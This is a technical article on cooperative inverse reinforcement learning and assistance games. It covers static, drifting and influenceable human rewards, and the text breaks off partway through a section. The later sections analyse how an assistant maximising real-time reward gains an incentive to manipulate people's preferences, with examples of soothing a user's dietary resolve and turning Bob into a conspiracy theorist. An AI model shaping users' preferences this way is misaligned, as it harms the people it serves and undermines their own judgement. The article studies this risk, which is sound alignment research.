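# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning when rewards change, the world is partly hidden and feedback is noisy

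## The original game and its three assumptions

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and an AI assistant working toward a goal that only the person knows at first. Both receive the same reward, the person's, so the assistant has a reason to find out what she wants and she has a reason to show it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal statement of value alignment, the problem of building machines whose actions serve the values of the people around them.

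Researchers now use "assistance game" for the wider family of models in which a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the family to the 2016 paper and to an earlier one by Fern and colleagues (2014) on "hidden-goal" decision problems. Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the environment, whereas in CIRL she is a player with her own strategy, which allows her to teach the assistant.

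Three assumptions keep the 2016 game simple enough to analyse. The human's reward never changes, both players see the whole state of the world, and the feedback is noiseless, meaning that the human knows her reward exactly and, in optimal play, acts on it without error. Real software users violate all three assumptions, and later work has relaxed each of them.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning takes its name from an older technique. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour, assumes it is optimal or nearly so, and infers the reward function behind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this technique to build a helpful machine. First, a robot that adopted the reward it inferred from a person's morning routine would try to get coffee for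 itself. They fix this by giving the robot one permanent objective, which is to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, the technique treats the human as an expert who acts as if nobody were watching. A person who makes coffee efficiently in front of a passive robot teaches it poorly. A good teacher would point out the spare supplies and explain what to do about a pot left on the heating plate, though neither is part of making coffee efficiently.

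### Decision problems with one actor and with two

CIRL builds on a standard model called a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each state and action. It also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The decision-maker always sees the current state. A solution is a policy, which maps states to actions. Fast algorithms can find the best policy, the one that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

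In a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, the decision-maker cannot see the state. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the state, and keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. After each observation it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying each state's probability by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. A classic theorem shows that the current belief contains everything an optimal policy needs from the past. POMDPs are still much harder to solve than MDPs, and no known algorithm solves them in time polynomial in their size.

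With several decision-makers who see different things, the problem becomes a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. A belief about the world is no longer enough for a player to choose well, because what one player should do depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen and on what the other thinks the first has seen. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains that these beliefs about beliefs make the general problem, which is NEXP-complete, so hard to solve. General algorithms take doubly exponential time.

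CIRL has two actors with different information, so it is formally a Dec-POMDP. Most of the theory in the 2016 paper depends on CIRL being unusually easy to solve for a Dec-POMDP.

### The game, part by part

The definition has these components:

- S, the set of world states.
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the human and to the assistant (R stands for "robot").
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions.
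- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters. The actual parameter θ is static, and only the human observes it.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the shared reward.
- P₀(s₀, θ), a probability distribution over the starting state and the reward parameter, which both players know.
- γ, the discount factor.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the current state and choose their actions. Both then receive the reward and see what the other did, and the next state is drawn at random.

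The human's policy chooses an action based on θ and the history of play, while the assistant's policy uses only the history. The history contains past states and both players' past actions, but not past rewards. The reward is the assistant's payoff, but the assistant's formal policy does not take its value as an input.

An optimal policy pair is the pair of strategies with the highest expected shared reward. A best response is the strategy that does best given the other player's strategy. In an optimal pair, each strategy is a best response to the other, but two strategies can be best responses to each other without being an optimal pair.

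When the human teaches or the assistant learns, it is because doing so raises the shared reward. The definition of the game does not require either behaviour.

### Why the assistant's belief is enough

The central theorem of the 2016 paper reduces the two-player game to a POMDP with a single actor. This actor is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not see θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and the human a decision rule, which is a table listing an action for every possible value of θ. The human then takes the action listed for her own θ.

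The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. It cannot see θ, so a hidden state is a pair (s, θ), and there are |S|·|Θ| such pairs. For any pair of policies in the original game, the coordinator has a policy with the same total reward. The converse also holds, because the coordinator uses only information that both players have, so each player can work out privately what it would have ordered. A NIPS reviewer of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objected to this step because the coordinator's orders include a rule for the human that the assistant cannot carry out. The proof in Hadfield-Menell's thesis resolves this by splitting the orders, so that the assistant and the human each simulate the coordinator and carry out only their own part.

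The coordinator and the assistant have the same evidence, so they hold the same belief about θ. If the decision rule in force assigns action δ(θ) to each θ and the human takes action a, then the values of θ with δ(θ) = a keep their relative probabilities, and the probability of every other value drops to zero. By the classic theorem on POMDPs, an optimal coordinator needs only the current state and this belief. So there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant acts only on the state and its belief, and the human acts only on the state, the assistant's belief and θ.

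The reduction avoids the doubly exponential complexity of a general Dec-POMDP, but the resulting problem is still large because the coordinator can combine any of |A_H|^|Θ| decision rules with any of |A_R| assistant actions. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in a cooking game where θ is the recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and the option to do nothing, each player has three actions, so two recipes give 3² × 3 = 27 coordinator actions and three recipes give 81. An exact solver took about 4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and with four it ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes.

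Their remedy relies on the assumption that the human in CIRL has full information. For any plan the assistant might follow, the solver can directly compute the value of each human action to a person with a given θ and keep only the best one. The number of actions to consider falls back to |A_R|, and a problem with six recipes takes about 0.3 seconds to solve. Even so, before *AssistanceZero*, researchers had only solved assistance games with around ten reward parameters or fewer.

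### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with an office-supplies task that has two rounds. In the first round the human acts while the assistant watches, and in the second the assistant acts alone. The human can make two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The assistant can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. The reward is θp + (1 − θ)q, where p is the number of paperclips and q is the number of staples. A person with θ = 0 cares only about staples, and a person with θ = 1 cares only about paperclips. The assistant starts with a uniform belief about θ over [0, 1].

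The second round is easier to solve. Because the reward is linear in θ, the assistant's expected reward depends only on the mean of its belief about θ, so it should act as if θ equalled that mean.

Now suppose the human gives what the paper calls a demonstration by expert: she makes whatever maximises her reward in the first round and ignores the effect on the assistant. She makes two staples if θ < 1/2 and two paperclips if θ > 1/2. (At exactly 1/2 she makes one of each, which has probability zero.) On seeing two staples, the assistant concludes that θ is uniform on [0, 1/2), with mean 1/4. Ninety staples are then worth 90 × 3/4 = 67.5 in expectation, against 50 for the mixed batch, so it makes staples. The assistant's best response to an expert leads to three possible outcomes:

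| Human makes | Assistant makes | Total | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

When an expert demonstrator makes staples, θ averages 1/4, so the expected reward is 92 × 3/4 = 69. By symmetry, the expected reward is the same when she makes paperclips, so the overall expectation is also 69.

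A human who anticipates how the assistant will respond can do better. When θ = 0.49, making two staples gives her 1.02 in the first round, while making one of each gives her 1. But two staples lead the assistant to make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each leads it to make the mixed batch, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The mixed demonstration is better whenever 51 > 92(1 − θ), or θ > 41/92 ≈ 0.446, and by symmetry up to θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Between those values, a human who is teaching the assistant makes one of each.

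To find what this is worth, let a be the lower threshold and 1 − a the upper one. The expected reward is

V(a) = 2 ∫₀ᵃ 92(1 − θ) dθ + 51(1 − 2a) = 51 + 82a − 92a².

The expert's threshold is a = 1/2, which gives V = 51 + 41 − 23 = 69. V is highest at a = 41/92, where its derivative, 82 − 184a, is zero and V = 51 + 82²/(4 × 92) ≈ 69.27. The assistant's response stays the same under the new thresholds, so neither player can gain by deviating.

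The gain is 0.27, about 0.4 per cent. It is small because teaching changes the outcome for only 10/92 of the possible values of θ, roughly one in nine. It is also close to the largest gain possible. An assistant that knew θ from the start would make the mixed batch for θ between 4/9 and 5/9, and the expected total would be 69.28. The example proves that when an assistant is built to expect expert demonstrations, its user can sometimes do better by giving a different kind of demonstration.

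A NIPS reviewer asked whether the result depends on giving the two players different actions. In this example it does. If both had the human's options, or both had the assistant's, the assistant could copy an expert demonstration, and the pair would do as well as if both knew θ. Teaching helps when the assistant will face choices that the human's best immediate action would not help it make.

Teaching can also work better than expert demonstration when the human and the assistant have the same actions available. In a second test, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated human move through a grid from the centre, after which the assistant started from a random cell. The expert path went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, so the assistant learned little about rewards elsewhere. The teaching path visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 random values of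 θ, teaching cut the assistant's average loss relative to knowing θ from 11.3 to 0.2 when three features determined the reward, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when ten did, according to Hadfield-Menell's thesis. The simulated human was programmed to teach, so these results measure how much teaching helps but are not evidence that people teach.

The office example also has a worse solution in which neither player can improve by changing strategy alone. In this solution, the players use a reversed code, where two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips". With the best thresholds for that code, the expected reward is about 68.28, since the human uses her own two items for the signal. If she follows the ordinary code while the assistant follows the reversed one, the expected reward falls to about 24.8. More generally, Hadfield-Menell proves that strategies in a CIRL game can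 be best responses to each other and still fall short of the optimum.

### Where each assumption enters

The game makes other assumptions besides these three. It has a single human, whereas *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) allows many humans with conflicting payoffs. Both players share a prior over θ, which a NIPS reviewer found strange and would have interpreted as the robot's own prior belief. Optimal play also requires the players to coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ.

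The word "static" in the description of Θ means that the reward doesn't change. Chance draws θ once, and the transition rule T changes only the world state. Evidence therefore accumulates and the assistant's belief only narrows, because an action from the first step is as informative about the human's wishes at the hundredth step as it is about their wishes at the first. The office-supplies result depends entirely on this assumption. If chance drew a fresh θ between the two rounds, the demonstration would carry no information about the second, the assistant would make 50 of each, and the expected total would be 51.5 however well the human taught. The definition can accommodate other choices. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ differ in every round, provided that nature fixes the whole sequence before play, and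 has the assistant respond to the human's action within the same round.

The order of play gives both players full observation of the state and each other's actions. The reduction to a single-actor POMDP depends on this. The coordinator's hidden state can be just (s, θ) only because θ is the one thing that one player knows and the other does not. If each player also had private views of the world, the hidden state would have to include everything each had seen, a record that grows with every step. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines this more general game, keeping θ static and adding a set of possible observations for each player, with a rule for how likely each observation is. Finding an optimal policy pair then becomes NEXP-hard, as for Dec-POMDPs in general. Teaching also depends on full observation, because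 the human can tailor a demonstration to the assistant's belief only if she can compute that belief, which she does from having seen everything the assistant has seen.

"Noiseless feedback" bundles together three different conditions, and the formal game imposes them in different places.

One assumption is that the human knows θ exactly. She learns it before her first move, so she never discovers a preference by trying something out and never misjudges what an outcome is worth to her. The speed-up of Malik and colleagues requires both this and full observation, because the solver needs the value that a person with a given θ places on each action.

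Another assumption is that the human makes no mistakes when she acts. The game's definition does not require this, since her policy can be any function of θ and the history. Solving the game for optimal policies introduces the assumption, and Malik and colleagues point out that the assistant's policy from the 2016 reduction is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose a person with θ = 0.9 makes two staples by accident. The assistant rules out every θ above 41/92 and makes 90 staples, for a total reward of 9.2. Two paperclips would have led to 82.8. A longer game could make this worse, because once a value of θ has probability zero, nothing the human does later can raise it. Common fixes give every action some probability. In Boltzmann-rational choice, for example, errors that lose more reward are less likely. How far the assistant should trust the human's choices also matters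 in the off-switch game, a related model in which she can shut it down.

The last assumption is that the assistant sees the human's action itself, with no faulty sensor, lost message or tampering in between. If this assumption fails, a person who knows she wants paperclips may correctly make two of them, and the assistant may still record two staples. The record would be the same if she had made staples by mistake, but here the error occurs between her action and the record, so better models of human error would not remove it.

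In the 2016 CIRL game, the assistant observes no reward, so none of these conditions is about noise in an observed reward. Its only evidence about θ, beyond the prior, is the human's behaviour. If it did observe rewards in the office example, it could learn θ in the first round, because a human who made two paperclips would generate a reward of exactly 2θ. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do let the assistant see, after each round, the reward that the two actions earned, but not what other actions would have earned.

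## Theory: rewards that change on their own

A person's reward can change for reasons that have nothing to do with her assistant. She gets tired, the season changes, or her employer gives her a new project. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) uses the term "passive non-stationarity" for change that past actions do not influence. This is the mildest departure from the assumption of a static θ, because an assistant that cannot influence θ has no reason to try.

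Some apparent changes in reward are consistent with a fixed θ. A person who wants coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon can have a single fixed θ if the world state includes the time of day, because the reward in CIRL depends on both the state and θ. In robotics, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) models a user's preferences as responding to the behaviour of other agents nearby, and learns both the preferences and how they change. The problem is harder when the assistant cannot see what changed θ.

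### When θ follows a known random law

Suppose θ changes by a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of its next value depends only on its current value, and both players know these probabilities. The human sees each new value and the assistant does not. *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Yeung and Zhang, 1999) introduced a model of this kind for a single decision-maker, called a "hidden-mode" MDP. The environment is in one of a few modes, each mode is an ordinary MDP, and the mode changes by a Markov chain that the decision-maker cannot see. A hidden-mode MDP is a special case of a POMDP, with the mode as one more hidden variable.

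The same step works for CIRL, though this is an inference from the 2016 proof and not a theorem in that paper. The imaginary coordinator's hidden state is still a pair (s, θ), and there are still |S|·|Θ| of them. The human now has more private information, because she remembers earlier values of θ that the assistant never saw. But she loses nothing by ignoring them, since future rewards and future values of θ depend only on the current one. The belief update gains a second half. After applying Bayes' rule to the human's action a, the coordinator moves the belief forward by one step of the chain:

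b′(θ′) = Σ_θ q(θ′ | θ) · b(θ | a),

where q(θ′ | θ) is the probability that θ changes to θ′.

Letting θ change does not put the planning problem in a harder complexity class either. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues showed in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* that helping someone with a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete even when the world is deterministic, which makes a fast general algorithm very unlikely. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) states that hidden-mode MDPs are also PSPACE-complete.

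Old evidence becomes less useful to the assistant over time. Suppose that at each step θ is redrawn from the prior with probability p and otherwise stays the same. An action from k steps ago is informative about the current θ only if no redraw has happened since, which has probability (1 − p)^k. Without newer evidence, the assistant's belief is an average of what it learned then, with weight (1 − p)^k, and the prior, with the remaining weight. At p = 0.01, the weight on what it learned halves in 69 steps, so the human has to keep teaching.

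Drift also helps because redraws give every value that the prior allows some probability again at each step. A slip can then no longer permanently rule out the human's true θ.

An experiment in *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) tests what happens when a learner ignores the age of its feedback. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on comparisons between responses, with data in which the preferred kind of response changes at a set time. When the change came late, most of the data reflected the old preference, so the standard method learned that preference and treated the newer labels as noise. A version that gave older comparisons less weight did much better, and it matched the standard method when the drift was small or absent. Adding the time step to the prompt made little difference. The drift was artificial, so the experiment doesn't measure how fast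 real preferences change.

### Paperclips and staples with drift

The office-supplies example shows how much drift it takes to change a decision. The human gives an expert demonstration in the first round, as before. Then, before the assistant acts, θ is redrawn uniformly from [0, 1] with probability p. If θ is redrawn, the second round's reward uses the new value. The assistant knows p but not whether θ was redrawn.

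Suppose the human made two staples. If θ stayed the same, its mean is 1/4, and if chance redrew it, its mean is 1/2. The assistant's overall mean is therefore

m = (1 − p) · 1/4 + p · 1/2 = (1 + p)/4.

Since only the mean matters in the last round, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved, the assistant can compare its options directly:

- 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m) = 67.5 − 22.5p.
- 50 of each are worth 50.
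- 90 paperclips are worth 90m = 22.5 + 22.5p, which is never more than 45.

Making only staples is best as long as 67.5 − 22.5p > 50, or p < 17.5/22.5 = 7/9 (about 0.78). Above that threshold, the assistant should make 50 of each. By symmetry, the same threshold applies after two paperclips. The human's own items add 1.5 on average, so the expected total falls linearly from 69 at p = 0 to 51.5 at p = 7/9 and stays there.

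An assistant that wrongly took θ to be static would always specialise. Below the threshold, specialising is still the right choice, so the assistant is overconfident but loses no reward. Above it, the mistake lowers expected reward by 22.5p − 17.5, which reaches 5 when p = 1. Small risks of change also add up. If θ is redrawn with probability 0.05 before each round and the human gives no more demonstrations, the assistant should specialise for 29 rounds and hedge from the thirtieth.

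A human who teaches should adapt as well. With p = 1/2, she expects her second-round θ to lie halfway between its present value and 1/2, which makes the mixed batch more attractive to her. Repeating the earlier comparison shows that she makes one of each when θ is between about 0.394 and 0.606, a range almost twice as wide as in the static game. Teaching then raises the expected total from 57.75 to about 58.28, a gain that is also about twice the static one. Making two staples becomes stronger evidence of a low θ, because only people with a lower θ than before still do it. An assistant with a teacher should therefore keep specialising even when p is somewhat above 7/9.

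### The online assistance game

All of this requires the players to know the law that θ follows, a requirement that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop. In each of T rounds, the human acts on the current value in a sequence θ₁, …, θ_T fixed in advance, the assistant responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The human can work out what every other pair of actions would have earned, while the assistant learns only the reward of the actual pair, which is called "bandit feedback".

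Let N be the number of possible preferences, M_H the number of human actions and M_A the number of assistant actions. A human policy π_H assigns an action to each θ, and an assistant policy π_A assigns a response to each human action, so the human's action works as a code for θ. The assistant cannot usefully learn θ itself, because the next value may be anything, but it can learn which response suits each human action.

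The measure of success is assistance regret, which compares what the players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence:

R_T^α = α · max over (π_H, π_A) of Σ_t r(π_H, π_A; θ_t) − Σ_t r(π_H^t, π_A^t; θ_t).

With α = 1, this is the full gap. With a smaller α, the players need to match only that fraction of the benchmark. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The benchmark is limited to the information about θ that the human's actions can convey, and it uses one code for all T rounds. A person who has few signals and wants different things in January and July might do better with a code that changes with the season.

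### Finding a good code

There are M_H^N · M_A^{M_H} pairs of policies. With ten preferences and five actions on each side, that is 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, which is too many to check one by one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first imagine a single planner who chooses both policies, then simplify the planner's problem in two steps.

The planner only needs to choose the assistant's policy, because the human can then pick her best action for each θ. That policy is a table with one row per human action, listing the assistant's response. For a given θ, the policy's value is the value of its best row.

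Second, extra rows have diminishing returns. A row worth 0.9 for some θ adds 0.9 to an empty table, but only 0.1 to a table that already has a row worth 0.8. Functions with this property are called submodular, and good approximate methods exist for maximising them, including when each human action can have only one row.

The method works with fractional tables, in which a row may be split between several responses, and then randomly rounds each one to a table with a single response per row. This rounding produces the factor 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. Suppose some θ requires a particular response, and each of four rows gives that response a weight of 1/4. The weights sum to 1, so this θ counts as fully served in the fractional score. If the method then draws each row's response independently, the chance that at least one row gets the required response is 1 − (3/4)⁴ ≈ 0.68. With more rows, each holding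 a smaller share, the chance falls toward 1 − 1/e. The planner's regret against this fraction of the benchmark grows as √T.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless RP = NP. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets from a collection so that they cover as many elements as possible. Each element becomes a preference, each set becomes an assistant action, and the human gets k signals that have no other effect. The reward is 1 if the assistant picks a set that contains the current preference. Since k signals can trigger at most k different actions, the best code earns reward on exactly the preferences that the best choice of k sets covers.

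Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections where some k sets cover everything from collections where no k sets cover more than slightly over 1 − 1/e of the elements. An efficient learner with a better guarantee could distinguish them if we ran it on randomly drawn preferences and checked whether any code it produced exceeded the lower figure. This test would never give a false "yes", and when the correct answer was "yes", it would return it with at least constant probability. Such a learner would therefore place every problem in NP in the class RP, which most complexity theorists doubt is possible.

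The hard cases in this proof draw θ from one unchanging distribution, so the difficulty comes from having to design a code with too few signals, not from drift. The result also concerns only the worst case, and performance could be much better in particular games.

### A steady human and an adaptive assistant

The real game has no planner, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human run the planner's algorithm herself, using the values of θ she has seen, and play her half of the result. The assistant does not know its own half and has to find it by trial and error. It keeps a separate learner for each human action, and each learner uses an algorithm designed to track a best response that changes occasionally.

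The pair's regret is at most the planner's regret plus the assistant's regret from tracking the human's policy, plus a small term for unlucky runs. The assistant's regret grows roughly as √(T × the number of times the human switches policy). If she switched every round, it would be proportional to T and the assistant would never catch up. A modified version of the planner's algorithm therefore switches only about √T times, partly by reusing the same random numbers each time it rounds a table. The assistant's regret is then about √(T · √T) = T^(3/4), which is also the overall rate, ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions.

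A shared code for announcing switches improves the rate to √T, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. After the preferences are fixed but before play begins, the two players draw a random string of human actions to use as an alarm. When the human's policy changes, she plays the alarm and then uses further actions to encode the assistant's new policy. With four actions on each side and a million rounds, the alarm takes 20 rounds, the message takes 4, and the chance that the alarm ever appears by accident is at most one in a million.

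These rates describe growth over very long games. If the unstated constant in the T^(3/4) bound is 1 and each side has four actions, the bound exceeds T, the total reward on offer, until the game has lasted tens of billions of rounds. The bound with the shared code exceeds T for tens of millions of rounds. The paper says the bounds' dependence on the numbers of actions may be loose, so actual learning could be much faster, but the theorems do not guarantee useful help within a human lifetime of interactions.

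The game allows an arbitrary sequence of preferences, but only under restrictive assumptions. Actions in one round can't affect the state in which the next round starts. The human must know each θ exactly and carry out a demanding algorithm. Unlike in the 2016 game, the assistant must see the reward it earned, so a real product would need an accurate rating after every interaction. In the shared-code version, the assistant doesn't need to see the reward because it follows the policy that the human encodes, but the players must agree on the code in advance.

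### Preferences that react to play

The guarantees also depend on the sequence being oblivious, meaning that nature fixes it before the first round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the players can suffer regret proportional to T in the adaptive case, where nature chooses each θ after seeing the earlier rounds.

The proof uses a guessing game with three preferences and two signals, where the reward is 1 if the assistant names the current preference. Over any set of rounds, at least one preference occurs in at most a third of them. A fixed code chosen in hindsight could ignore that preference, give each of the other two its own signal, and be right at least 2/3 of the time.

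During the game, nature can keep the players' chance of recovering the preference at or below 1/2. Given the history, the two players randomise independently, so the assistant can recover a preference more than half the time only if it answers some signal with that preference more than half the time. This can hold for only one preference per signal. If two preferences are recovered more than half the time, they therefore use up both signals, and the assistant answers with the third less than half the time whichever signal the human sends. Nature calculates these chances from the history and picks a preference that the players will recover at most half the time. The regret is therefore at least (2/3 − 1/2)T = T/6.

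This bound applies to full regret (α = 1), but the efficient algorithms are designed to reach only 1 − 1/e of the benchmark. In the three-preference game, (1 − 1/e) × 2/3 is about 0.42, which is below 1/2, so the example does not rule out this weaker goal. The same argument does rule it out with five preferences and four signals, because the benchmark then earns at least 4/5 per round, and (1 − 1/e) × 4/5 is about 0.506, which is above 1/2.

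The proof assumes that nature always picks a preference the players are likely to misunderstand. People's tastes may not change this way in response to an assistant, so a guarantee might still be possible under a narrower assumption about how they change.

Regret also becomes harder to interpret when preferences react to the policy. Ordinary regret compares a policy with alternatives on the θ sequence that occurred, even though an alternative might have produced a different sequence. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example in which one particular first move makes every later round a total loss whatever the player does. A player who makes that move has zero ordinary regret, because no later choice would have helped. The paper proposes "policy regret", which compares the player's result with what would have happened under a different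 course of action from the start. In this example, policy regret grows in proportion to T.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent, but Arora and colleagues show that one can if the opponent reacts only to a limited number of recent rounds. The player repeats each action for a block of rounds, long enough for the effects of earlier actions to fade, and learns from the block's average. With a finite set of actions, policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). Their setting has a single player and no code to agree on, so extending the result to an assistance game would require another proof.

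## Theory: rewards that the assistant can change

If an assistant can change what the human wants, different actions can lead to different preferences for judging the result. The 2016 game doesn't need a rule for choosing among these preferences, because the human wants the same thing throughout.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the assistant's actions can change θ. It introduces the model with an example in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for fast food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. An assistant that had learned to maximise her eventual satisfaction could have avoided this conflict by soothing her worries about her health, which is easier than keeping her on a diet. Alice would end up satisfied, but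 her earlier self might have been horrified.

### A model in which θ can move

The model is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has the states S and actions A of an ordinary MDP, and only the assistant acts. It also has a set Θ of reward parameters that the human could come to have, and a separate reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the probability of each next world state and next reward parameter.

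The DR-MDP's transition rule can change θ, unlike that of the 2016 game. The DR-MDP is simpler in other ways, because the human takes no actions and the assistant knows every reward function and how θ changes. The assistant has nothing to learn, so any remaining difficulty must come from the change in θ.

Carroll and colleagues use θ for the human's whole "cognitive state", which includes everything about her that affects how she rates an outcome, such as her beliefs and moods. In practice, R_θ is the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would output if applied to her in that state. A person's reward function may therefore change when she eats breakfast and is no longer hungry. They acknowledge that hunger is a doubtful example of a changed preference, but they think it would be very hard to separate preferences from everything else that affects a rating.

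Let r_t(θ) = R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) be the rating that someone with reward parameter θ would give to what happens at step t. This rating exists even if the human has a different θ at the time, because people have views about what should happen to them after they change. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of r_t(θ) over all H steps. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the human could reach. Choosing a policy then means favouring some of these θ over others.

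### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The simplest ambiguous example has a man called Bob and an assistant with two actions. Showing Bob conspiracy theories puts him in an "influenced" state for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his "natural" state. The two versions of Bob rate the actions as follows:

| Judge | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
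| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the assistant never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob wants to see them at every step, so no policy satisfies both.

One apparently fair rule is to let Bob judge each step as the person he is at that step. The assistant then maximises the *real-time reward*, the sum of r_t(θ_t). Starting from natural Bob, doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step costs 100 once and earns 100 at each later step, for a total of

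−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Over two steps, inaction earns a reward of 20 and influence earns 0. Over three steps, influence earns 100 and inaction 30, and over ten, influence earns 800 and inaction 100. To maximize reward, the assistant should therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

The 2016 game includes discounting, but this only weakens the result. If the interaction never ends, influence is better when −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ) > 10/(1 − γ). This simplifies to γ > 0.55, and researchers usually set γ much closer to 1.

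To prevent influence over 100 steps under real-time reward, natural Bob would have to score the first act of influence below −8,900, and the required score would keep falling as the horizon grew. A defender of real-time reward could say that he would have given such a score if he really minded. Carroll and colleagues compare adjusting ratings in this way to strategic voting. If natural Bob may do it to get his way, so may influenced Bob, and the ratings never stabilize. Adding the ratings together also assumes that 100 points mean the same thing to both versions of Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute.

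Maximizing real-time reward can even lead the assistant to act in a way that every version of a person opposes. In another example, the person's original self assigns a reward of 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while her altered self assigns 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Both selves prefer inaction, but the altered self rates both options higher, so the assistant gets more reward by keeping her altered. Over ten steps, inaction yields a total of 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then stopping yields 185.

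### What counts as influence

To say whether an assistant influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the assistant always does nothing. The *natural reward evolution* is the probability of each sequence of θ values under π_noop. A policy influences the reward if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy optimal under it influences the reward.

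This definition includes side effects. An assistant has an influence incentive if every optimal way of pursuing its objective changes θ, even if θ plays no part in that objective. Some earlier definitions counted only cases where the system could gain by controlling θ.

The inaction policy can be hard to identify in practice. Social media researchers have compared recommendation systems with a reverse-chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all, and each baseline gives a different measure of influence. Even an assistant that only asks questions may change θ while trying to learn it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while answering, so the preferences they express can depend on how a question is worded and whether it asks them to choose between options or put a price on them.

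### Why adding θ to the state does not settle whose judgement counts

In the previous section, we added the changing θ to the hidden state. We can do the same here by defining the state as the pair (s, θ). A single fixed reward function can then depend on both, and the DR-MDP looks like an ordinary MDP.

But someone still has to choose the values of that function. When θ changes from natural to influenced, the reward for that step could come from either version of Bob, or from someone else. The obvious choice is the current θ, which gives the real-time objective that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The drifting games of the previous section also scored each round by that round's θ, but this created no incentive to influence θ because the assistant could not affect it.

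Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this point. For any rule U that scores a complete history of states, reward parameters and actions, there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. In this MDP, the state records everything that has happened so far, and the only reward comes at the last step and equals U. Any answer to the question of whose judgement counts can therefore be represented as an MDP, and contradictory answers can be represented as separate MDPs, so we cannot learn which answer is right by turning the problem into an MDP.

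We may not be able to tell from the numbers in the model either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When she is tired, she assigns a reward of −100 to a nudge and 10 to inaction. Once energised, she assigns 100 to a nudge and −100 to inaction, and says that she would want nudges even when tired. Bob's case has the same rewards and transitions. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of influencing Bob, but any rule that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike.

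This argument depends on the model leaving out what makes the two cases different. A fuller description could include, for example, that conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but doubt that designers could anticipate and record every such fact for an assistant that handles many kinds of situations.

### The reluctant poet

If the assistant has a reason to change θ because θ affects the score, the natural remedy is to score with a fixed θ. Under the *initial reward* objective, the assistant maximises the sum of r_t(θ_0), where θ_0 is the human's reward parameter at the start, so later changes in θ don't affect the scoring. This works for natural Bob, and the assistant never shows him conspiracy theories.

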